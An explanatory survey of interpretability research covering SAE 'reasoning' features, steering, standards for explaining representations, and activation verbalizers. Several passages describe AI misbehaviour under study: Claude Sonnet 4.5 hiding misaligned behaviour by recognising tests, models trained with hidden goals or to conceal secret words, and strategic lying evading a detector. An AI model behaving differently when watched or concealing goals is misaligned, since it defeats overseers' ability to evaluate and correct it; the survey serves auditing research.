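Other researchers have looked for SAE features that represent reasoning in general, rather than particular intermediate results such as Texas, "spider" and 14. They compare a model's activations on worked solutions with those on ordinary text. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) suspected that this comparison finds features for words common in reasoning, such as "wait" or "let".

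Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) may capture a cue word such as "wait" but miss reasoning that is spread over many directions. Suppose an activation has a strength of 1 along a direction for "wait", and whatever else distinguishes the reasoning is spread evenly over 100 other directions, with a strength of 0.1 in each. The two parts contribute equally to the activation's squared length. But an SAE's sparsity penalty in effect subtracts a fixed amount from every coefficient and sets any that would become negative to zero. If that amount is 0.2, "wait" keeps a strength of 0.8 and the other 100 directions are set to zero. They prove a general version of this result for an idealised SAE that already has the right dictionary. They present it as a motivation for their experiments, since it treats reasoning simply as variation across many directions.

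**Choosing candidates.** The researchers used two collections of written reasoning, one of difficult mathematics problems and one of questions from many fields, and compared each with general web text. They sampled 1,000 texts from each source and cut them to 64 tokens. For each text, they recorded a feature's highest activation, then calculated the standardised difference between the two kinds of text:

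d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on other text) / pooled standard deviation.

They kept the 100 features with the largest d for each combination of model, layer and collection, and tested 22 combinations across six models. In the 14 main combinations, which involved two Gemma 3 models and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, the average d of the chosen features ranged from 0.675 to 1.043, so these features clearly distinguished the two kinds of text.

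If a feature tracks reasoning, a few words from a worked solution shouldn't activate it in a text that contains no reasoning. For each feature, Ma and colleagues found the words and short phrases that activated it most, then inserted a few of them into web text. They tried several methods, such as putting three words at the start or scattering them through the text, and classified the feature by the method with the strongest effect. Across the setups tested, between 45% and 90% of the candidate features became more active.

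That range seems lenient because it includes effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations. A feature that tracked reasoning might respond slightly to "therefore" because the word often introduces reasoning. In the 14 main combinations, 1,036 of the 1,400 candidates responded at least weakly, but 614, or 44%, showed a large effect of at least 0.8.

The other 364 candidate features had no clear response to inserted words. Ma and colleagues used another model, Gemini 3 Pro, to test up to 20 of these per combination, 248 in all. Gemini proposed an explanation of what each feature detects and then wrote two kinds of counterexample. The first was text without reasoning that matched the proposed pattern, and it counted if it raised the feature above half of its highest activation on the reasoning texts. The second was a paraphrase that kept the reasoning but changed the wording, and it counted if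 the feature stayed below 5% of that highest activation. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three valid counterexamples of each kind.

None of the 248 features passed the test, and Gemini classified 236 of them with high confidence as tracking something other than reasoning. Some responded to phrases that introduce a plan, such as "Let's break down", and others to formal phrasing such as "We are given".

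This is strong evidence against labeling a feature "reasoning" just because it is more active on worked solutions. It is weaker evidence that SAEs have no reasoning features, because a determined search might find counterexamples to almost any label. Testing the same procedure on features whose meaning nobody disputes would show how often it rejects a correct label. Ma and colleagues also leave open the possibility that a model spreads reasoning across many features or represents it non-linearly. Their tests measured how features respond to text that contains reasoning, while the Dallas and calendar experiments traced how a model reached its own answer. A model could use Texas as an intermediate step in reaching the answer "Austin" without having a feature for reasoning in general.

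**Steering.** Ma and colleagues also strengthened the three highest-ranked features for the mathematics collection, one at a time, in layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct. They added twice each feature's highest activation and measured accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions:

| Steered feature | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
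| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

None of the features improved accuracy, and two reduced it substantially. GPQA has four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%. The first two features may therefore have disrupted how the model gives its answers more than how it reasons.

Ma and colleagues warn that neither an improvement in test scores after steering nor the lack of one shows whether a feature represents reasoning. Strengthening a feature for "wait" could make a model write "wait" more often, which may change the rest of its answer and even improve it. The researchers point to earlier work in which simple changes of wording raised scores on these tests.

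### Does a reasoning direction survive training?

Some researchers have proposed that a single direction separates reasoning from recalling facts. One training method uses such a direction to guide reinforcement learning and keeps it fixed throughout. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) tested whether the direction stays the same when training changes the model.

Nabi ran the small model Qwen3-0.6B on 200 mathematics problems and 200 trivia questions of similar length. Before reinforcement learning, one direction separated the two groups almost perfectly. Nabi then repeated the analysis on a public version of the model trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. A direction still separated the groups perfectly, but it was a different direction. The average cosine similarity between the old and new directions was 0.453, or an angle of about 63 degrees.

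A direction that researchers find in one version of a model may need to be checked again in the next, even if a new probe works as well as ever. The change in angle doesn't by itself show that the old direction has stopped working, since two directions 63 degrees apart can both separate the same groups. The change is also weak evidence about how the model reasons. A classifier given only the words of the questions scored 0.991 on a scale where 1 is perfect separation, so the direction could represent the difference in vocabulary between mathematics problems and trivia. Nabi makes no claim about whether the way the model solves problems changed.

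### Starting from behaviour

Results like these support an argument that Friedman and Duede (2026) make in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. They argue that methods that match directions or circuits to mental states such as beliefs and intentions are "too fragile" to give the results that the field needs. They propose starting instead with severe tests of how a model behaves across a range of realistic contexts. Mechanistic tools would still have a role, but as part of the study of behaviour.

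One approach is to measure a change in behaviour precisely and then look for its internal causes. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, asked two models to judge who was in the wrong in everyday moral disputes. In some prompts, they suggested that the person telling the story was at fault. This reduced accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% in Gemma-4-E4B-it and from 72.3% to 62.5% in a distilled DeepSeek model. But the models seldom mentioned the suggestion in their written reasoning. The researchers found mentions in at least 4 of 500 Gemma responses and at least 113 of 500 DeepSeek responses.

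A model's responses vary from one run to the next, which makes it hard to see what a change of prompt has caused. Im and colleagues therefore kept the text of a response fixed and compared the model's next-token probabilities at each point in it, with and without a suggestion in the prompt. They then trained a small network to turn one set of probabilities into the other by editing the activations in a middle layer.

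For comparison, they trained another version to reproduce the other prompt's activations instead of its output probabilities. It brought the activations closer together but was worse at reproducing behaviour. In DeepSeek, it recovered 20.4% of the difference between the outputs, compared with 47.8% for the version trained on probabilities. In Gemma, it moved the outputs further apart. This supports Friedman and Duede's insistence on behaviour, because similar activations did not reliably come with similar outputs.

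The edits with the most effect were often at the words of the question and at indents, line breaks and punctuation marks. Im and colleagues then patched the models' own activations at these positions, and conclude that a substantial part of the suggestion's influence passes through these positions. Someone reading the written reasoning would probably not have checked them.

The main objection to relying on behaviour is that very different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. The philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case, a machine now known as Blockhead that seems intelligent only because it looks up every reply in an enormous table. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, note that critics in effect treat language models as approximations of Blockhead. Conversation alone could not show whether these critics were right.

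The same two philosophers give a more practical version of the objection in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026). They imagine a doctor who asks a model about a puzzling case. The model may have scored 95% on a test of diagnosis by relying on superficial cues that fail in this case. The doctor could ask how well it has done on similar cases, but which cases are similar depends on the patient's disease, which she is trying to find out. She needs to know whether the process behind the model's past successes also applies to this patient.

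Llama's answers to questions about months show what behaviour and interventions can each add as evidence. When Feucht and colleagues asked about intervals of up to a year, most of Llama's errors were on questions whose answers wrapped around past December. A rotation would be no harder at the end of the year, so this pattern is some evidence against it. But the errors alone couldn't show which step had failed. On questions that Llama got wrong, such as "twenty months after October" (where the sum is 30), patching its activations into an addition problem produced the correct sum in 63% of interventions. In those cases, Llama had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

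Internal evidence can still support rival explanations, because flexible alignment maps can match almost any algorithm to a network. The best results so far come from testing an internal explanation against behaviour in situations the researchers didn't use to find it, as Feucht and colleagues did when they copied sums between tasks. Friedman and Duede's proposal allows such experiments, so they and their critics disagree more about where to begin than about which evidence to collect.

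### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz think such findings can show more than how a model reached one answer. They start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected, and they distinguish three tiers of understanding that a language model might have.

*Conceptual understanding* means connecting the different ways in which the same thing can appear. Their main example is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages. When researchers forced the feature to ten times its highest normal activation, the model claimed to be the bridge. Two results from the work on word directions also support this tier. The "spider" direction was active when the prompt only described the animal, and when the researchers replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's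 capital, language and continent. Across 192 such swaps, which also covered months, animals and numbers, 76 produced the predicted answer, or 101 at double strength. The rewritten texts in Ma and colleagues' study test for this kind of understanding, and the supposed reasoning features failed because they didn't respond to the same reasoning in different words.

*State-of-the-world understanding* means connecting concepts into facts and keeping track of how the world changes. The Dallas experiment is relevant to this tier because the model connected Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin, and its answer changed to match when researchers changed the state. But the experiment doesn't show whether the model represents geography or what people write about geography. It also doesn't test whether the model tracks changes in the world. Othello-GPT is better evidence of tracking because it updates its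 representation of the board after every move, though only within a game.

*Principled understanding* means grasping a rule that unifies many facts, so that a model doesn't have to memorise them separately. Beckmann and Queloz cite small networks that memorise their training examples for a long time and then abruptly begin to solve new ones, usually as their internal structure becomes simpler. Llama's addition neurons are good evidence for this tier in a larger model. The same small group of neurons handles numbers, months, weekdays and hours, and it also matters for prompts worded differently from those the researchers used to find it. This evidence supports a grasp of addition but not of cycles, since Llama often failed to convert a correct sum into the right month and did surprisingly badly when Feucht and colleagues asked it to do modular arithmetic explicitly.

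Beckmann and Queloz accept that a model can have these forms of understanding and still rely on memorised text and rough heuristics. In their 2026 paper, they go further and argue that a model's answer usually comes from many mechanisms working in parallel, some sound and some not, so finding a sound one isn't enough to show understanding. They now tie understanding to sound mechanisms that the model reliably uses in the right situations and that control its output.

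By that standard, the route through Texas is promising, but one successful swap doesn't show that this route controls the answer when the shortcut is also active. Llama's addition neurons come closer to meeting the standard, because switching them off ruins the model's arithmetic, but the model can still compute a sum correctly and give a wrong answer. To establish this kind of understanding, researchers would have to measure how often a model uses the sound mechanism on the questions people ask, and how often another mechanism overrides it.

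## When has a researcher understood a representation?

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) defines understanding for any agent, human or artificial, so the definition can apply to a researcher studying a network as well as to the network itself. An agent understands a property of a system if it has an internal model that captures real regularities in the system, is connected to the system by stable rules, and supports reliable predictions. A researcher who steered a language model along a thousand directions and recorded each result could predict the result of repeating a trial. But her notes would be a list no shorter than the observations themselves, and they wouldn't help her predict the effect of a direction she hadn't tried.

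Freeborn applies the definition to neural networks, but it also works for researchers. It leaves open how closely the researcher's model must follow the network's own steps, what she should be able to do with it, and whether human words can express it. Researchers have proposed at least four standards that settle these questions differently: a true account of the mechanism, success at prediction and control, a vocabulary that people and models share, and a translation of activations into sentences.

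### A true account of the mechanism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set four conditions for a mechanistic explanation:

- *Model-level*: it explains the network itself. This excludes explanations of a larger system that includes tools or several models, and explanations that rely on reading the model's written reasoning.
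- *Ontic*: it refers to things that really exist in the network. This excludes idealisations that help people predict behaviour but correspond to nothing inside.
- *Causal-mechanistic*: it follows an unbroken chain of causes from input to output. This excludes correlations, general laws, and statements of purpose such as "this head is for copying names".
- *Falsifiable*: some experiment could show that it is wrong. This excludes stories that fit any result.

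An explanation must also get the intermediate steps right. Suppose a network calculates x(y + z) by adding first. Given x = 2, y = 3 and z = 4, it computes 7 and then 14. If we explained the network as multiplying first, we would expect it to compute 6 and 8, and then 14. This explanation gives the right output for every input, so it is what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call behaviourally faithful. It isn't *explanatorily* faithful, which would require the values it gives for each layer to closely match that layer's activations. The idea that Llama finds months by rotation fails in the same way.

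This standard assumes that a network has one true set of steps to match, which the work on rival circuits gives some reason to doubt. Meeting the four conditions also doesn't guarantee understanding. A printout of all the weights, with instructions for multiplying them, would arguably meet every condition and reproduce every activation exactly, but nobody could learn much from reading it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that researchers already have complete knowledge of this kind, but think a good explanation must compress it into a form people can grasp.

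How far to compress an explanation of a network depends on the researcher and the purpose. Dmitry Vaintrob has remarked that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision". A rough account may be enough to steer a model, but a guarantee about its behaviour requires a much more precise one. The choice also depends on the researcher's theories, including the assumption of sparse, linear features that comes with using a sparse autoencoder (SAE). So even if they judge explanations by compression, two researchers could agree about every measurement and disagree about whether they had a good explanation.

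The account of how Llama adds 6 and 8 before it answers "February" comes close to meeting the standard for one step of the calculation. It names the neurons and traces their effects, and it passed tests that it could easily have failed. But it gives developers little to act on, since anyone who wanted reliable dates would do better to let the model use a calendar program. Explanations like this are mainly useful for science. They could also help with safety assurance, because someone who knew the whole mechanism could predict what a model would do with untested inputs, but in practice they cover only small parts of a model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that explaining a single model may not explain a system of many interacting agents, just as studying one bird may not explain a flock.

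### Prediction and control

In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and his team explained why they had stopped trying to reverse-engineer entire networks. Their main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour. The rate of such behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0% because the model had become better at noticing that it was being tested. Researchers built a steering vector for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it, which raised the rate to about 8%. This made the test work again, even though the researchers only partly understood what was going on in the model.

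The team recommends choosing a *proxy task*, which stands in for the real goal and gives measurable results on today's models. Researchers should try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and develop new ones only when these fail. A proxy task can itself test understanding. In one study, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged colleagues who didn't know the goal to discover it. But a proxy task can be misleading, since a lie detector that reacts only to statements like "I should lie now" could get a perfect score and still miss a model that lies strategically.

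The Sonnet result shows why researchers still need to explain a representation they can control. Subtracting the vector may have revealed how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. It may also have made the model behave badly by weakening something else, such as its caution. The Google DeepMind team considers telling these effects apart a core difficulty. A steering vector can mix several concepts, so researchers would need to know more about what this one represents.

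Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose a version of the standard that isn't limited to safety. They call research actionable if it leads people to make decisions outside interpretability that they wouldn't otherwise have made. They rate research on how exactly it specifies what to do (*concreteness*) and how well anyone has tested whether doing it helps (*validation*). A paper that ends by suggesting that its findings "could inform safety research" scores low on both.

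Orgad and colleagues object that researchers often compare interpretability methods only with one another. They want comparisons with ordinary alternatives, such as prompting and fine-tuning. They also want evidence that a method works on other models and leaves unrelated abilities intact, and that its explanations help the people who need them. A developer trying to fix a fault gains little from learning that layers 7 and 9 interact. A radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depended on clinically relevant features, not which pixels the model responded to.

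The usual objection is that nobody can predict which discoveries will be useful. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader asked how Newton or Darwin could have foreseen the effects of their theories before inventing them. In interpretability, the induction circuit began as an explanation of tiny transformers, and according to Orgad and colleagues it later influenced the design of Mamba, a different kind of language model. A reviewer who insisted on an immediate application might have rejected the original work. Orgad and colleagues accept that exploratory research is necessary, and ask only that the field keep track of what its findings make possible.

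*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, raises the less familiar objection that work on understanding and work on improving a score can't really proceed side by side. Once researchers judge every method against baselines that need no access to a model's internals, only the methods that raise the score survive, whether or not they explain anything. This is a fair warning about incentives, but the search for a hidden goal shows that researchers can also measure understanding.

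The standard of prediction and control suits debugging best, because a developer who wants to remove a fault can measure whether it is gone and whether anything else has broken. The Sonnet vector meets this standard for one set of tests but fails the mechanistic standard, because it doesn't explain how the model recognises a test or how that recognition changes its answers.

### Do sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods?

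SAEs have become the main test case for this standard. The Google DeepMind team spent much of 2024 trying to make them reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer features, and later regretted using this as their measure of progress. They couldn't say how much a smaller error mattered. They learned more from trying to use SAEs. They had predicted that probes built from a few SAE features would handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary probes, but this was mostly false. SAEs also did poorly at removing knowledge from models. But they helped researchers find things they hadn't thought to look for, such as features for whether a model knows facts about a person. The team concluded that SAEs are good for discovery, but that a researcher who already knows what to study should collect examples of it and use a simpler method.

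Steering provides the most direct comparison. In 2025, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues introduced AxBench, in which a model has to follow an instruction while working in a given concept, such as baseball. Another model gives each answer a score from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept, and the overall score is the harmonic mean:

3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept).

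An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets a total of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the total zero. A method therefore gets no credit for forcing baseball into an answer that no longer makes sense. SAEs did worse than several simple methods, and prompting did best.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that the features had the wrong labels. In May 2026, they reported results using labels from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag their own posts. For each feature of an SAE for Gemma 2, they measured how often it was active in each post and found the tag that its activity predicted best. They discarded rare tags and features with little effect on the output, then kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs from each forum. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature, whereas AxBench had used the same strength for all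 of them.

On several forums, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. Prompting did better overall. The comparison with LoRA is uneven because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from the original AxBench concepts and their own scores from the new ones. Prompting also improved on the new concepts, possibly because their labels were simpler, so LoRA might have improved as well.

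The result is more encouraging for science than for engineering. Steering with features scored nearly as well as prompting on including the concept, so the new labels usually predicted what steering would do. This was still largely true when the researchers skipped the step that selected features by their effect on the output. A label based only on when a feature is active could therefore often predict what the feature does, which earlier labels had done less well. But for someone who only wants a model to write about baseball, prompting is the better choice. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in a finished product.

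### New words for machine concepts

A label such as "baseball" works because people already have the concept. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that many of a model's concepts will differ from ours, so the nearest human word will be misleading. They treat interpretability as a communication problem and propose inventing words, some to teach models precise human concepts and others to give people names for concepts that so far only the models have. A useful word has to be general enough to apply in many situations and specific enough to be informative.

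Researchers can teach a model a new word by adding a token to its vocabulary and training only that token's embedding. They write prompts that contain the word, choose answers that fit its intended meaning, and adjust the embedding until the model tends to give such answers. Because the other weights stay fixed, the model responds to texts without the word exactly as before. The new embedding works rather like a steering vector that a user can put into a sentence and combine with other words.

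Hewitt and colleagues demonstrated the idea with a word that controls the length of a model's answers and another that makes its answers more varied. People already have both concepts, so the demonstrations support only the half of the proposal that says people can give a model a word for something they want. They don't show that people can learn a new concept from a model, which is the other half.

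The best evidence for learning in that direction comes from chess. Orgad and colleagues report that Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) found new concepts in AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human, and could teach them to grandmasters. Teaching these concepts doesn't require a full account of how AlphaZero chooses a move, so the work can meet the vocabulary standard without meeting the mechanistic one.

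Some concepts that affect a model's behaviour may be impossible for any human to understand, even with good explanations and plenty of time. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these "alien concepts". If models rely heavily on them, interpretability can't fully succeed by any standard that depends on human understanding. They therefore propose a conjecture, the principle of explanatory optimism. Its weak form holds that people can understand most of what matters for the behaviour of systems like today's neural networks. They offer no argument that the conjecture is true, and their definition of the systems it covers isn't yet precise enough for anyone to prove it.

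A word may mean different things when a researcher and a model use it. Joshi and colleagues compare this to meeting speakers of an unknown language who say a certain word whenever it is cold. The word could refer to the temperature or to the speakers' discomfort. Likewise, a model that gives short answers when it sees a new word may have learned that the word means "use few words" or "leave out the explanation". To find out which, researchers would need questions whose answers can be short and still include an explanation. A shared vocabulary is most valuable for science, especially where models have learned more than human experts know. For safety assurance, it provides terms for stating a claim about a model, but no evidence that the claim is true.

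### Translating activations into sentences

Researchers can ask another language model to describe an activation in ordinary words instead of inventing new ones. The model they study is the target, and the model that writes the description is the verbalizer, which is often a copy of the target. In Patchscopes, researchers copy one activation from the target into the verbalizer while it processes a prompt such as "What is the name of the city?" If the two models are the same, the verbalizer needs no extra training. In Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), researchers first train the verbalizer to answer questions about activations, and they copy the activations of every token in a layer.

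A verbalizer's correct answer could come from three places. The target's activations may contain information that the researcher could get only by looking inside the target. They may contain only the input text, which the researcher already has. Or the verbalizer may have learned the answer in its own training. Suppose the input mentions the United States and the question is about the country's currency. A verbalizer that recovers the words "United States" from the activations can answer "dollar" even if the target never learned that fact.

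Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested these possibilities on models with eight billion parameters. They started with six sets of questions from earlier studies, on topics such as currencies and athletes' sports. A copy of Llama that read only the input text and the question, without any activations, got 64% right on average. LIT got the same score, and Patchscopes got 38%. With Ministral, the text-only approach got 68%, compared with 61% for LIT and 27% for Patchscopes. These questions therefore couldn't show that verbalizers reveal anything about the target.

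They next trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations and had ordinary Llama answer from the reconstruction. This method matched or beat LIT on four of the six sets of questions. The result shows that LIT's verbalizer could work by reconstructing the input text and answering from it, but doesn't prove that it does.

For a stricter test, Li and colleagues invented people with a country, a favourite food, a favourite sport and so on, and trained the target on their biographies. The verbalizer hadn't seen these, so it could learn about the people only from the target's activations. In one version, the details suited the person's name, as when a name common in a country belongs to someone from there. In another, the researchers shuffled the details, and in a third they made up both the names and the details. These are the results for Llama on the person's country:

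| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details suit the name | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| Shuffled details | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Made-up names and details | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LIT did well only where a guess from the name would also do well. When the details were shuffled, the verbalizer's answers matched the original details more often than the shuffled ones the target model had learned.

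The researchers also reversed the test by training the verbalizer on made-up people and giving it activations from a target model that had not been trained on them. Depending on the question, LIT was still right 12–45% of the time and Patchscopes 24–50%. Guessing accounts for some of this, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but the verbalizer was confidently giving information that the target could not have contained.

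The evidence shows more clearly that a verbalizer can invent an answer and attribute it to the target. It is less clear that verbalizers fail to pass on information the target does have. In a related experiment, a linear probe trained on the target's activations found the right detail only 18–38% of the time. The activations may have held too little readable information about the made-up people for even a perfect verbalizer to do well.

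### Natural language autoencoders

A newer method, the natural language autoencoder, checks each description by trying to reconstruct the activation from it. In this method, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, a verbalizer turns an activation into English and a second network, the reconstructor, turns the English back into an activation. The closer the result is to the original, the larger the verbalizer's reward. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) contrasts the method with SAEs by noting that an English description replaces the SAE's list of dictionary coefficients. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) notes as an advantage that researchers can use the reconstruction to measure how much of the activation a description has kept.

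A description can identify an activation without explaining it. In the two-unit toy network, the activation (2, 1) belongs to a true English sentence. If the verbalizer writes "an English sentence", the reconstructor's best reconstruction is (0, 1), halfway between true and false, and the squared error is 4. Writing "a true English sentence" reduces the error to zero, so training encourages the verbalizer to mention that the sentence is true. But quoting the input, "Paris is in France", would also reduce the error to zero, as would writing "banana" if the two networks had come to use that word as a code for this activation. All three descriptions receive the same reward, but only "a true English sentence" describes what the activation represents.

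Developers make private codes less likely by first training both networks on Claude-written summaries of the preceding text. But that also trains the verbalizer to describe the text, which is what Li and colleagues worried about. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment by Chalnev that illustrates the gap between identifying and describing. The descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were still better at classifying the same activations.

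Other experiments suggest that the descriptions contain more than the text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether Qwen3-8B could work out facts that it doesn't readily state about a text, such as the native language of someone writing in English. The model read either the text or descriptions of four to eight of its own activations from that text. It did better with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question. However, the verbalizer had received a lot of extra training and might have learned to spot such clues itself. A fairer comparison would use a model with similar training in describing texts.

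The best evidence comes from models fine-tuned to hide a secret word. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used four base models, each with three fine-tuned versions that concealed "moon", "ship" or "snow". Verbalizers trained only on the original models still produced the secret word at 14–27% of the positions in the text. All three versions of a model received the same text, so neither the text nor the verbalizer's general knowledge could explain why different words appeared in the descriptions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of the fine-tuned one and verbalized the difference, which revealed the secret word for most of the models they tested.

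These successes fit with what Li and colleagues found. The verbalizers had already learned the word "moon" and only had to detect that it was active, whereas the made-up biographies involved names and facts that weren't in their training data. A verbalizer may be good at reporting familiar concepts in an unfamiliar combination but bad at reporting facts that are new to it. That would be a serious limit for an auditor, who can't know in advance whether a model's hidden information is new to the verbalizer.

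A description that reveals "moon" meets the translation standard but not the mechanistic one, because it doesn't explain how the model keeps the word out of its answers. It is still very useful for debugging, since an auditor who reads it can then test the model's behaviour with questions about the moon. Descriptions are much less useful for safety assurance. The verbalizers failed to mention the secret word at 73–86% of positions, so an auditor who finds nothing suspicious in a few descriptions has learned little. Orgad and colleagues consider it largely unsolved whether interpretability can support credible claims that a model has no dangerous mechanisms. A first step for verbalizers would be to measure how often they miss secrets of many kinds, including facts the verbalizer has never learned.
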